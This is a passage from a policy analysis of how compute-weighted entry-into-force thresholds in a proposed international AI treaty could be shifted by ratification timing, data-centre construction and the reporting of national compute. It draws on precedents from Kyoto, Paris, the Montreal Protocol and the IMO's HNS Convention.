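India had tried to bargain in June 2016, when its foreign ministry linked progress on Paris to India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports. The group did not admit India, and India ratified anyway. It had only 4.1% of the counted emissions and many other governments were about to ratify, so it could not have delayed the agreement for long. Russia's threat had worked better because no other ratifier could take its place.

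The rush to ratify brought the treaty into force but did not keep the United States in it. The United States left in November 2020, on the first day it could, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes.

### What moving shares add

In 2016 the deadlines came from an election and a meeting. When a trigger uses current shares, changes in those shares can also create a deadline. In the four-state example, A and B together start above the 55% threshold, but their combined share falls because they grow more slowly than C and D. If A deposits its ratification at once, the two can meet the threshold on their own only if B deposits before their combined share drops below 55%.

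| B deposits after | Coverage with fixed shares | Coverage with current shares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 70% | 58.3% |
| 15 months | 70% | 55.1% |
| 20 months | 70% | 49.6% |
| 24 months | 70% | 45.2% |

With fixed shares, the treaty will start if B deposits its ratification in any of these months, but with current shares B has about fifteen months to do so. The EU took twenty months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after signing it. If B took as long, its deposit would come too late to start the treaty under current shares.

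A and B therefore have a reason to deposit soon and to coordinate. But A gains nothing from an early deposit if B misses the deadline, so each may hesitate until it sees that the other is serious. They could deposit on the same day, as China and the United States did, after obtaining their parliaments' approval.

If A and B miss the deadline, they need a third state. After two years, coverage would be 74.2% with C or 71.0% with D, so either would be enough, and A and B could still make them compete. Late in the fourth year, D's share passes 45%, and the other three can no longer reach the threshold without it. By waiting, D, which started with 10% of compute, would gain the kind of veto that Russia gained when the United States rejected Kyoto.

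Waiting has the opposite effect for A, which soon loses the veto it starts with. If A held out for three years and eight months, about as long as Russia did after the American rejection, its share would fall to about 17.5%. The other states know that a slow-growing state has to get any concessions it wants early.

With current shares, a state that opposes the treaty may be able to block it just by delaying another state's ratification. Suppose that D wants the treaty to fail. A year's delay in B's parliament can leave A and B permanently short of the threshold unless C or D joins, whereas with fixed shares it would only postpone entry into force. To cause the delay, D can call for another study or offer B something in return for postponing the vote.

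Supporters can also benefit from waiting. If C and D both deposit immediately, they cover only 30% at first but pass 55% within a week of the second anniversary. They can refuse every concession that A and B ask for and wait until their own growth meets the trigger.

The United States, whose share has been rising, could also wait for its growing share to meet the threshold. At a 75% threshold, it would have needed a partner in mid-2026 but not a year later, if it kept receiving the same share of new deliveries. If the treaty used recalculated shares, a partner that held out for better terms could lose its leverage within that year, but it could keep that leverage if shares were fixed at their mid-2026 levels.

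All this assumes that governments can forecast shares. A state that waits because it expects its share to grow may lose its supply of chips if export policy changes. Estimates of national compute are also so uncertain that A and B could not know whether their opportunity would end after fifteen months or eighteen, which gives them another reason to deposit early.

### What research on ratification dates has found

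Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, models the timing of ratification as a game in which each government decides in each period whether to join. The model assumes that membership becomes more valuable over time. If one government's ratification makes joining more attractive to others, they ratify sooner, and economists call the ratifications strategic complements. If it makes staying out more attractive, for instance because outsiders enjoy the benefits without the costs, the others delay, and the ratifications are strategic substitutes.

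Wagner used ratification dates to estimate which effect was stronger for the Montreal Protocol. According to *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the field by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), the ratifications were complements, which shortened the time to ratification by an average of 208 days, or 12%. Trade ties seem to have mattered most. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa suspect that the effect is weaker for other treaties, because the Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with states that had not ratified.

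The two figures imply that ratification would otherwise have taken nearly five years on average. But the Protocol entered into force less than sixteen months after its adoption, so many of the states in the data must have joined when it was already in force and their deposits could not affect whether it started. The estimate therefore describes how ratification spreads better than how states bargain before a treaty's threshold is met. Even if A's deposit shortened B's ratification time by 12%, B would need about seventeen and a half months instead of twenty, which is still too long.

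Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, estimate a similar model from the ratification dates of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. In their model, countries can also leave and are uncertain how much they will gain when others join. In their simulations, measures that strengthen the complementary effect can bring forward the date by which all countries have joined.

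Expectations can also matter before anyone ratifies. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, by Narita and Wagner, models agreements built around a new technology that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. When switching is costly, more than one adoption rate is possible in the model, because each country's choice depends on what it expects others to do later. A and B face a similar problem. *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, by Cole, Lake and Zissimos, models an agreement that requires a minimum number of ratifications, and finds that expectations about other countries also affect how hard domestic interest groups lobby. If that holds for a compute treaty, a forecast that coverage will soon fall below 55% could discourage the treaty's supporters in B and so make that fall more likely.

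Theory also suggests that a minimum participation rule can make more states willing to join, because no member has to bear the costs until enough others have joined. The best evidence in the survey is Leinaweaver's 2012 study of 55 environmental agreements, which found that agreements with participation thresholds and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications. Bellelli and colleagues suggest that such terms make commitments more credible. The study does not prove that thresholds caused the difference, since negotiators may include them in treaties that already have strong support.

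That comparison is only between treaties with a threshold and treaties without one, so it does not show whether states ratify faster when their weights can change. Wagner's estimate does not show this either. The nearest evidence concerns production of the resource rather than the date of ratification. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) finds that strategic behaviour before the negotiations increased world production of chemicals whose past output could determine countries' later limits.

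### Domestic politics and the count

Many ratification dates probably have little to do with coverage. According to the survey, Cazals and Sauquet studied 41 global environmental agreements and 99 countries between 1976 and 1999 and found that developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections and developed countries soon after them. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 treaties and 162 countries and found that states were less likely to ratify if their constitutions required more than a simple majority in parliament.

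Several Kyoto deposits fit this explanation. According to the United Nations list, the European Community and its fifteen member states all deposited on 31 May 2002. They had agreed to meet their emission limits jointly, and their deposits left coverage far below the 55% threshold. Australia deposited on 12 December 2007, nine days after a new government took office. The Protocol had by then been in force for almost three years, so Australia's share no longer mattered to the trigger.

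Russia is a harder case. Buchner and Dall'Olio (2004), in *Russia*, argue that accounts of its delay often overlook domestic forces, but their own study confirms that the president played a key role. Henry and Sundstrom found that ministries, businesses and campaign groups were fairly evenly divided. In a 2003 survey that Greenpeace arranged, 80.7% of respondents had never heard of the Protocol. Domestic politics therefore left Putin free to choose when to ratify, and the threshold gave him a reason to wait.

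Similarly, President Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a vote in the Senate, so he could coordinate the US deposit with China's. He would have had much less control over the date if the treaty had needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

The domestic explanation is therefore strong for most states but weaker for the few large ones whose deposits decided the outcome, and these states matter most in a weighted trigger. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, also stress the importance of securing early ratification by key players.

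Current shares are no safer when a state ratifies late for purely domestic reasons than when its government is holding out for concessions, because the delay lowers coverage by the same amount. If B deposits its ratification after twenty months because of an election, coverage is still 49.6%.

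## How building or moving compute changes the count

A state that delays its deposit accepts whatever growth in compute occurs in the meantime. It can also change the shares directly by building data centres or attracting chips from other countries. If the trigger uses current shares, these changes can affect the result at any time before the threshold is crossed.

### How many chips it takes

The examples below use a threshold of 55% and a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of what chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Suppose one more state is about to deposit its ratification, and it and the earlier ratifiers together hold 11.2 million. Its deposit will bring coverage to 56%, past the threshold.

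The non-ratifiers hold the other 8.8 million chips. If they add x million before the deposit arrives, coverage will be 11.2 / (20 + x), which equals 55% when x is 0.364. Adding slightly more than that keeps coverage below 55%. If they instead draw chips away from the ratifiers, just over 0.2 million is enough, because each chip moved lowers the ratifiers' total and raises the non-ratifiers'.

Ratifiers can use the same methods to bring the treaty into force. At 54% coverage, they hold 10.8 million of the 20 million chips, and adding 0.444 million brings them to the 55% threshold (11.244 / 20.444). To stay at 55%, they have to add 1.22 chips for every chip non-ratifiers add.

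For a world stock S, coverage C and threshold T, non-ratifiers have to add S(C − T)/T to bring coverage down to the threshold, and ratifiers have to add S(T − C)/(1 − T) to bring it up. If existing chips move from one group to the other instead, only S|C − T| has to move.

| Coverage | Who acts | New compute needed (millions) | Or compute moved from the other group (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | Non-ratifiers | 0.36 | 0.20 |
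| 54% | Ratifiers | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 70% | Non-ratifiers | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 40% | Ratifiers | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Epoch AI's later figures imply a stock of about 31 million for mid-2026. With that stock, every amount in the table would be 55% larger, so 0.36 million would become 0.56 million.

Near the threshold, these amounts are tiny. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, the world adds 46 million H100-equivalents, or about 126,000 a day on average, so 0.36 million is about three days of additions. At the more recent rate of 2.6-fold, it is about four days. Coverage would take longer to fall by a point, because the ratifiers are adding chips too. If the non-ratifiers' yearly growth factor is 1.35 times the ratifiers', coverage falls from 56% to 55% in about seven weeks without anyone trying to lower it.

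One data centre could also be enough. According to Epoch AI, xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than a million above its size at the end of 2025. If a country that hadn't ratified the treaty hosted that expansion, coverage would fall from 56% to 53%.

A treaty could assign compute to countries by location, owner or user, and that choice determines what counts as moving it. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI. Both companies are American, so the contract doesn't change any country's share. But if the treaty counted compute by the user's country, a similar contract in which a company inside the treaty rented compute to one outside it could lower coverage from 56% to 54.5% without any chips moving.

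With coverage at 70%, the non-ratifiers hold 6 million and would need about 5.5 million more. That is more than Google, the company with the most compute, owned at the end of 2025 (roughly five million, by Epoch AI's estimate). The 5.5 million figure holds only if the ratifiers build nothing. If the ratifiers' compute grew 2.6-fold over the year, the non-ratifiers' would have to grow about fivefold. A government that tried this would have to spend enormous sums, and other governments would notice.

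When the total is near the threshold, ordinary construction decides whether the trigger is met, and nobody can show that a particular data centre was built for diplomatic reasons. Errors in measuring national compute are also far larger than one percentage point.

### Commercial demand and tight supply

Companies buy AI chips to make money, so a huge build-up for diplomatic reasons is unlikely. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips by the hour has risen by about 30% this year because demand exceeds supply. But coverage near the threshold is still at risk, because a data centre built for profit lowers it as much as one built for political reasons.

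Commercial demand also makes deliberate manipulation cheaper. A government doesn't have to buy the chips itself if it can grant a planning permit or a grid connection a month early, and officials routinely make such decisions to attract investment. Companies that expect the ratifying states to limit training runs may also put their next data centres elsewhere, which would lower coverage even if they didn't want to block the treaty.

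The other objection is that chip supply is limited. Europe 2031 argues that manufacturers already produce AI chips at close to maximum capacity, so building more data centres in Europe would probably not change the world's total compute. In its scenario where Europe adopts an ambitious policy, Europe's share rises from 5% to 15% by 2031, while the United States loses about 9 percentage points and China about 1.5. Coverage would then fall by about 9 points if the United States had ratified and Europe had not, and rise slightly if both had ratified.

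When supply is fixed, the effect of a purchase depends on who would otherwise have received the chips. In the example with 56% coverage, the non-ratifiers need to buy just over 0.2 million chips if all of those chips would have gone to ratifiers. If the chips would have gone to other non-ratifiers, no purchase can change coverage. If the two groups would have split the chips in proportion to their present stocks, the non-ratifiers need about 0.36 million, almost the same as when extra production is possible. Tight supply therefore makes the effect of a purchase harder to predict, but it does not make small changes in coverage difficult.

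Construction time is a more serious obstacle. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives 12 months as the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre and about four months as the fastest construction of a leading facility so far. Europe 2031 forecasts that large projects in Europe will take several years. A government that learns in March of a deposit planned for April cannot build a data centre from an empty site in time, but it can speed up a project that is nearly ready. If the treaty counts only running chips, the government can also help companies install chips they have already bought. CoreWeave, a cloud company, cut its installation time in 2025 from about three months to weeks.

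### What happened before other deadlines

The best-measured case is an IMO rule that limits nitrogen oxide emissions off North America from the engines of ships constructed in 2016 or later. Under the rule, construction begins when a shipyard lays the keel (the first part of the hull) or reaches a similar stage. The work required is small, with a minimum of 50 tonnes or 1% of the estimated structural material, whichever is less (Fray 2019, *Now you see them*).

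For the United States' *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023), the Environmental Protection Agency looked up the keel dates of 9,518 ships that entered American ports in 2021.

| Year of keel | Ships entering US ports in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 465 |
| 2014 | 535 |
| 2015 | 2,150 |
| 2016 | 8 |
| 2017 | 24 |
| 2018 | 104 |

Shipyards kept building ships in 2016. They completed 585 of the ships in the group that year, but only one of these had a keel laid in 2016. Of the 532 completed in 2017, 529 had keels laid in 2015 or earlier.

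The United States suggests that shipbuilders and owners may have laid keels early to avoid the limits, or that a 2014 amendment may have weakened the incentive to install cleaner engines. Before the amendment, ships built from 2016 would have had to meet the limits in any control area that IMO's members created later. Afterwards, an owner could send older ships to North America and use new ships with cheaper engines elsewhere. The amendment can therefore explain why so few ships with newer keels called at American ports, so the table probably exaggerates the worldwide drop in keel laying. But the amendment does not explain why yards finishing ships in 2017 used keels from 2015.

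According to TradeWinds (2016), shipbuilders in China and Japan placed up to 200 orders with their own yards before the end of 2015, intending to sell the ships to buyers who would then avoid the cost of the new equipment. In 2019, Fray found 72 contracts for dry cargo ships, all dated 2015, that had entered a fleet database only in 2019. TradeWinds later reported that yards were using 2015 keels for new ships in 2022 and after, and that Norway wanted the rules for a planned control area to cover contract and delivery dates as well as keel dates. The shift in keel dates has been measured, and avoidance was very probably its main cause, although no figure separates the effect of avoidance from that of the amendment.

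A clause that counted planned data centres, or sites where construction had begun, would encourage the same behaviour, because pouring a foundation costs far less than filling a building with chips. Counting only installed chips would make that behaviour much more expensive.

The evidence from refrigerants is more mixed. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' limits depend on how much they produced and consumed in certain baseline years. For HCFCs, a group of ozone-depleting refrigerants, the original schedule would have frozen production at 2015 levels, according to EPA's *Montreal Adjustment*. In 2007, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* replaced this with the average of 2009 and 2010. Those years still lay ahead, so a country could raise its future limit by producing or using more. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had urged the parties to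 use 2007 levels to prevent "spiralling HCFC production" (EIA (2007)). The group was warning about future growth, but it also saw signs that production was already growing rapidly, so high output in 2009 and 2010 would not by itself prove that anyone expanded because of the baseline.

HFCs, which replaced HCFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits them, gave developed countries a baseline from 2011 to 2013, years that were already over. Most developing countries received a baseline from 2020 to 2022, and a smaller group one from 2024 to 2026, according to EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment*. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reported that some Chinese producers sped up construction so that their plants would be ready before the baseline years.

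Securities Times' *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑* (2023) reports that producers expected China to divide its future quota according to their sales in those three years, so they sold at a loss. One common HFC cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000. At Juhua, a large producer, HFC sales to outside customers rose by 46% in 2020 while prices fell by 32%. By September 2022, the industry had roughly twice as much capacity for the three main HFCs as it had used in 2021. A representative of another producer, Sanmei, asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected the quota.

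These companies were open about their motive, but they were competing with one another for shares of a national quota. Some of Juhua's additional sales may have replaced a rival's, so the figures do not show how much this competition raised China's national baseline. China's HFC consumption in 2023 was 85% of its limit, according to EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. An inflated baseline could have produced this gap, but so could the baseline formula, which adds 65% of a country's HCFC baseline to its average HFC consumption.

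Other countries have aroused suspicion too. EIA (2025) reviewed eleven new national plans and found that several of the countries had reported "anomalously large increases" in HFC consumption during the baseline years. Five of the eleven used less in 2024 than their average for those years, as one would expect if they had stocked up, but the other six used more. EIA blames uncertain data and the baseline formula for much of the problem. The best evidence of a measured effect on world production is still the study by Auffhammer and colleagues of the older chemicals that the Montreal Protocol first controlled.

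All these cases offered a larger reward than a trigger usually would. A higher baseline let a company or country sell or use more HFCs, and laying a ship's keel in 2015 saved the cost of cleaner engines. A larger weight in a trigger gives a state only more power to bring the treaty into force or block it. If drafters also used the trigger's compute figures to set each state's later limit, states would have a stronger incentive to raise those figures.

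Moving chips is most like reflagging ships, since an owner can shift a ship's tonnage to another country's total by changing its registration. Finland's ratification brought the ballast water convention's coverage to 35.1441%. Coverage would have stayed below the 35% threshold if owners had moved about 1.8 million gross tons, roughly a dozen of the largest oil tankers, to the flags of countries that hadn't ratified. Owners who wanted more time to buy treatment equipment had a motive, but no evidence suggests that any of them changed flags for this reason. Doing so would also have gained them only a month, because Panama ratified in October.

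### Building before an announced date

If a treaty fixes shares on a date announced in advance, only chips installed by that date count, and they count until the treaty enters into force. Governments and companies therefore have a reason to buy chips sooner.

Suppose a state has 44% of the world's compute and would normally increase its stock by 8% in the month after the reference date, about what 2.6-fold yearly growth implies. If it installs those chips just before the reference date and other states don't speed up their own installations, its share on that date is about 46%. With a threshold of 55%, it gains a veto because the other states together hold only about 54%. If shares were recalculated, it would lose the veto a month later when the other states received their own deliveries, but it keeps the veto if shares are fixed on the reference date.

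If all states brought forward their purchases equally, their shares would stay the same and they would all have paid extra for early delivery. That outcome is unlikely because supply is tight. The states or companies that paid most would gain share, and a country under export controls might be unable to compete at all.

Averaging counts from several dates would weaken some of these moves. Compute is a stock, so under a single count by location or user, a state could host or rent chips briefly around the reference date. If the treaty averaged counts from four quarters, chips present for only one quarter would have one-fourth of the effect. Averaging would not remove the incentive to build early, though. China's HFC producers kept up their price war throughout a three-year baseline.

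### Whether Article 18 restrains a signatory

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. The duty therefore applies while building or moving compute can change the count. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless that is unduly delayed. A state that never signed has no such duty and may build as much compute as it likes.

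Even for signatories, the duty probably does not prohibit building ordinary data centres. Article 18 forbids acts that would make later compliance impossible or pointless, but it does not require a state to comply with a treaty before it enters into force. Under a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, which would limit training runs and monitor chips, a signatory could add 0.4 million H100-equivalents and still observe the training limit and admit inspectors later. The case against the signatory would be stronger if the treaty limited each state's stock of chips and the signatory built several times its allowance before the limit applied.

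Delaying entry into force is also different from defeating a treaty's purpose. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, the clauses on entry into force apply from adoption, so signatories must accept the agreed way of counting. But those clauses do not oblige anyone to help reach the threshold. A signatory may lawfully decline to ratify, and this can delay the treaty more than building any data centre would.

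Other signatories could reply that a state acts in bad faith if it builds only to keep the treaty out of force. They might have a case if they obtained a government document stating that purpose, or if the state filled warehouses with chips it never used. They would rarely find such evidence when the count is near the threshold, because the state needs little new compute and can give a commercial reason for it.

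The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, is not a party to the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law. A signatory can also end its duty under Article 18 by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

After entry into force, ratifiers have other remedies if states outside the treaty build compute rapidly. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories. He also recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre. Withdrawal would free ratifiers from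 a treaty that no longer protects them, but it would not stop outside states from building.

To restrain signatories before the treaty enters into force, drafters would have to add a separate duty, such as giving notice of every large data centre before it opens. Signatories would have to apply that duty provisionally, as governments did with GATT. Advance notice would make sudden changes in coverage easier to foresee, but states that had not signed could still build without giving it.

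## How the timing of disclosures changes the count

A government can also change coverage by publishing figures for existing compute, without building or moving any chips, because a depositary can count only the compute it knows about. Publishing a figure for an existing data centre takes a day, compared with the months needed to open a new one.

### Four ways to change the total

Suppose the ratifiers hold 52 units of compute and the other states hold 48. Coverage is 52%, below a 55% threshold. The table shows what the depositary would calculate if one group's reports were wrong by 6 units.

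| Who misreports | Error | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifiers | 6 too many | 58 / 106 | 54.7% |
| Ratifiers | 6 too few | 46 / 94 | 48.9% |
| Non-ratifiers | 6 too many | 52 / 106 | 49.1% |
| Non-ratifiers | 6 too few | 52 / 94 | 55.3% |

In the last case, the treaty takes effect even though the ratifiers' share is three percentage points below what it requires. Honest disclosures have the same effects. Coverage rises when a ratifier reveals chips it had kept secret and falls when a non-ratifier does.

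A state that wants to keep the treaty out of force therefore has a reason to stay outside and report all its chips, or even more than it has. If true coverage is 56%, the non-ratifiers can bring reported coverage below 55% by claiming slightly more than 1.8 units that do not exist. An outsider that wants the treaty to bind its rivals while it remains free has a reason to hide its chips instead, and it can do so until the treaty takes effect.

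Hiding enough compute to matter would be difficult. The 5.5 units needed to lift coverage from 52% to 55% equal about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, given a world stock of 31 million. A state would have to spread these across some 170 sites to stay under Scher and colleagues' estimated detection limit of about 10,000 per site. But if the treaty accepts only government reports, even a publicly known data centre isn't counted until its government reports it.

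### The HNS Convention of 1996

The HNS Convention, a shipping treaty, had this problem with its ratifiers. It provides compensation for damage caused by hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) carried as cargo, such as chemicals and liquefied gas. The shipowner's insurance pays first, and an international fund pays most of what remains, up to a limit. Companies that receive the cargo finance the fund in proportion to the tonnage they receive.

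Under Article 46 of IMO's *1996 HNS Convention* (1996), the treaty could enter into force only after twelve states had ratified it, including four with fleets of at least 2 million units of gross tonnage each. IMO's Secretary-General, the depositary, also had to have received information that companies in the ratifying states had taken in at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo in the preceding calendar year. Only cargo in the fund's general account counts towards this amount, which excludes oil and liquefied gas because they have separate accounts.

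Because the threshold is an amount rather than a share, the depositary needs no figures from non-ratifiers. But a ratifier's cargo counts only if the ratifier reports it. Article 43 required states to send their data when they deposited their instruments and every year after that, but set no penalty for failing to do so.

By April 2010 the HNS Convention had 14 ratifications, two more than required, but was still some way from entering into force, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *International Conference on the Revision of the HNS Convention* (2010). States had ratified without sending cargo reports, or had stopped sending them. IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018) calls this "a serious obstacle". It also cites the heavy work of reporting the vast range of packaged goods, and a rule that charged owners of liquefied natural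 gas even if they were outside the ratifying states' jurisdiction.

### No data, no ratification

Governments adopted a new protocol in April 2010. Article 20 of IMO's *Protocol of 2010 to the International Convention on Liability and Compensation* (2010) requires a state to submit its cargo data for the preceding year with its instrument, and the Secretary-General must refuse any instrument that arrives without the data. Each ratifier must then send new data by 31 May every year until the protocol enters into force, or be suspended as a contracting state until it reports.

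Other penalties apply after entry into force. The fund's assembly can decide that a state must compensate the fund for losses caused by its missing reports. The fund also withholds compensation for damage in that state, permanently if the state has not reported within a year of a warning. Claims for death and injury are exempt from this withholding. The protocol also made reporting easier by dropping packaged goods from the cargo that states must count.

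Norway's ratification in 2017 is the earliest recorded in the *Document Library* of the IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills and are preparing the new fund. Eight states had ratified by early 2024. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden deposited their ratifications together on 14 April 2026, bringing the number to twelve.

IMO's *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention* (2026) reported almost 28 million tonnes of cargo in 2025 for the four new states and more than 22 million in 2024 for the eight earlier ones. Unlike the Paris Agreement's table, IMO did not add figures from different years, even though the sum was well over 40 million. It waited about six weeks for the eight states' reports for 2025. According to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026), the conditions were met on 29 May with 49,484,117 tonnes, and the protocol will enter into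 force on 29 November 2027.

Any of the twelve states could have caused a longer delay. Losing either the Dutch or the Belgian cargo would have put the total below 40 million tonnes. If any other state had missed the 31 May deadline, even Slovakia, which reported zero tonnes, its suspension would have left only eleven contracting states. IMO's reporting guidelines provide a separate form for states with nothing to report, so that the depositary can tell a report of zero from a missing report. Finland ratified on 30 June and became the thirteenth contracting state, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026).

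### What the rule cured and what it cost

The 2010 rule ensured that every state included in the count had supplied data, but the yearly figures could still be late. The IOPC Funds' library dates the circular with the 2021 data to March 2023, almost ten months after the reporting deadline, though IMO may have caused the delay.

The rule also did not guarantee complete figures. A storage company that receives cargo for a client can pass its reporting duty to that client, and companies have to report general cargo only if they receive more than 20,000 tonnes a year. Suppose a terminal receives 60,000 tonnes for four clients, 15,000 tonnes each, and the clients receive no other cargo. The state's total includes all 60,000 tonnes if the terminal has to report, but none if the duty passes to the clients, because each is below the threshold. IOPC Funds' *2010 HNS Convention* (2023) warns of this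 effect and recommends making the physical receiver report, but most of the states it surveyed preferred to keep the option. A compute treaty that exempted small users would lose data in the same way if cloud companies could pass their reporting duty to their customers.

The rule probably slowed ratification. The protocol took sixteen years to gain twelve ratifications, and none came in the first six. International Chamber of Shipping's *The HNS Convention* (2026), from a shipowners' association that supports the treaty, says governments "remained slow to act" because of the work cargo reporting required. Before they could ratify, governments had to identify the companies concerned and pass reporting laws. IMO's *Guidelines on reporting of HNS contributing cargo* (2013) says uniform reporting also needs decisions by the fund's assembly, which cannot meet until the treaty is in force. IMO's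 members agreed on voluntary guidelines for the meantime. Even in 2023, only seven of the twelve states that completed IOPC Funds' questionnaire had identified the companies that would have to report.

Nobody knows how fast states would have ratified the protocol without the rule. The 1996 text received 14 ratifications in 14 years, only slightly faster than the protocol's pace, and ratifications without data had brought it no closer to its cargo threshold. The rule may therefore have delayed deposits much more than it delayed entry into force.

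### Late reports, revisions and revealed sites

Late figures would distort a compute trigger far more than a cargo trigger. The eight earlier HNS ratifiers reported about 21.6 million tonnes for 2025, close to their 2024 total, so the 2024 figures would have worked almost as well. If a state's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a year-old figure is only 38% of its current compute.

Using commercial data instead of government reports would not remove the delay. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of an analysis of chip ownership because its figures were not yet final. At the same growth rate, the world's stock increases by about 27% in a quarter.

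States could also influence the count by timing their revisions. If coverage was just below the threshold, a ratifier could raise it by reporting that it had undercounted its chips. If coverage was just above the threshold, a non-ratifier could lower it with the same kind of report. Either report might be true, but checking it could be difficult. The IMO's verification of fleets for the ballast water convention took months. To verify a revised chip count, a depositary would have to inspect the buildings that house the chips, or accept the figures of a government that refused it access.

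A state with an unreported site can also choose when to reveal it. Suppose that, on the reported figures, the next deposit will bring coverage to 56%. A non-ratifier that reveals 2 units the day before the deposit lowers the result to 54.9% (56 / 102) and keeps the treaty out of force. If it reveals them the day after, and the crossing is final, the treaty proceeds. Conversely, a ratifier whose deposit would bring coverage to only 54% on the reported figures can reveal 3 units with its instrument and raise the result to 55.3% (57 / 103).

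The HNS practice of asking only for national totals before entry into force might make governments more willing to report, because they would not have to disclose where their chips are. But other states could not check a total without a list of sites, so they could not tell whether a government that added 3 units to its total had revealed real ones or made them up.

### When a figure is missing

The treaty needs a default rule for states that do not report. In the earlier example, ratifiers hold 52 units and other states hold 48, but now one state with 20 units does not report. Its last report is a year old and shows 7.7 units. A secretariat's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, similar to the uncertainty in Epoch AI's sales data, so the estimate could range from 13.3 to 30 units. True coverage is 52%, and the treaty should not start.

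| Default rule | Coverage if a non-ratifier is silent | Coverage if a ratifier is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Last reported figure | 59.3% | 45.3% |
| Estimate by the secretariat | 47.3% to 55.7% | 48.6% to 56.4% |
| Exclusion from the count | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Refusal of the instrument | No instrument to refuse | 32.0% |

Using the last reported figure requires no judgement, and for merchant fleets it would usually be close enough. With compute, a fast-growing state can keep its old weight by not reporting new figures. In the example, the treaty enters into force among states that hold barely half of the compute because a non-ratifier stopped reporting.

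Exclusion is worse, because leaving a state out has the same effect on coverage as recording its compute as zero. Kyoto's table left out Ukraine's emissions in this way. Under this rule, an outsider that wanted the treaty to bind its rivals would not report its compute.

An estimate is the most accurate option on average, but it can fall on either side of the threshold, so the secretariat's choice of method could decide whether the treaty takes effect. A formula written into the treaty would limit that discretion. It could multiply a state's last disclosed figure by the growth in world compute since then, which would give the correct 20 units here because the example assumes average growth. A state whose compute is growing faster than average could still reduce its weight by not disclosing its new total.

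The IOPC Funds may already use estimates. Homan (2024), in *Reporting Requirements for States*, explains that a small number of their 121 member states never submit oil reports, and that the Funds may charge companies based on estimates and withhold payments to those states' authorities. But these powers apply only to members, which have something to lose.

For the same reason, refusing the instrument would solve only part of the problem for compute. A state that wants to join would have a strong reason to report. But until the depositary accepts its instrument, the state's 20 units count with the non-ratifiers' compute, which is why coverage falls to 32% in the table. The depositary would still need a figure for those units. A trigger that uses shares also needs data from states that do not want to join, which the HNS trigger never did. Such states have no instrument to refuse and no treaty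 benefits to withhold.

Drafters could therefore refuse instruments of ratification that arrive without data and use estimates for non-ratifiers. Deliberately high estimates would protect early ratifiers from the treaty taking effect before they hold the required share, but would let an outsider obstruct the treaty by withholding its data. Low estimates would have the opposite effects.

Suspending ratifiers that stop reporting could also let a government that regretted its ratification stall the treaty without formally withdrawing. If the ratifiers have 56% and a member with 5 of those points stops reporting, excluding it from both the ratifiers' share and the total lowers coverage to 53.7% (51 / 95). Keeping that member in the count with an estimated figure would prevent this.

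### Cut-off dates and bans on revision

A treaty with fixed shares can settle every state's weight permanently by setting a cut-off date for reports and banning later revisions, as Kyoto did. After the cut-off, a state can reveal a site or admit inspectors without changing coverage, so the trigger no longer gives it a reason to hide or exaggerate its compute.

The ban on later revisions also preserves any error that remains at the cut-off. If a state has 20% of the world's compute but hides a quarter of its holdings until after the cut-off, its official share is 15.8% until the treaty enters into force. Drafters can reduce this risk by publishing draft figures and letting other states challenge them before they become final. Without a ban, the shares would not be fixed, because a state could still change its weight by revising its report of what it held on the reference date.

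With current shares, each new set of figures needs its own cut-off. For example, states could report by the end of March the compute they had on 31 December, and the depositary could use those figures for every deposit from April to the following March. Corrections and newly revealed sites would be included only in the next set. A government could then calculate the effect of its deposit in advance, and no one could change the result by revealing a site the day before the deposit.

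But by the end of that period, figures for 31 December would be fifteen months old and the world's stock would have grown 3.3-fold. If states reported each quarter's figures within a month, the oldest figures in use would be four months old and the stock would have grown about 1.4-fold. States could still time their disclosures for the cut-offs, but they would have to do so before knowing which deposits would follow.

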